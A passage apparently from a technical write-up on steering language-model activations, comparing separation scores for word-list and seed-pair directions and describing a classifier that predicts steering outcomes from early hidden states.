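where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations.

Both signs have close equivalents for a word list. The agreement between differences corresponds to the PairDir score of the seed pairs. The engineer should measure separation on the keyword-free texts. In the two-by-two example, those averaged 0.3 and 0.2, so with a standard deviation of 1, $d'$ is only 0.1, although it could be very high if computed on the seed words. Braun's results come from texts, though, and nobody seems to have checked whether agreement between table rows predicts steering equally well.

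Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares hidden states with and without steering over the first few generated tokens, then predicts the outcome. On concepts it hadn't seen, its F1 score averaged about 0.72 across the three outcomes, and it was most reliable at recognising steering that was too strong. An engineer searching for a good strength can therefore abandon a bad setting after about six tokens. They trained the classifier on difference-in-means and probe directions, so anyone using it with a word list should first compare its predictions with some complete outputs.
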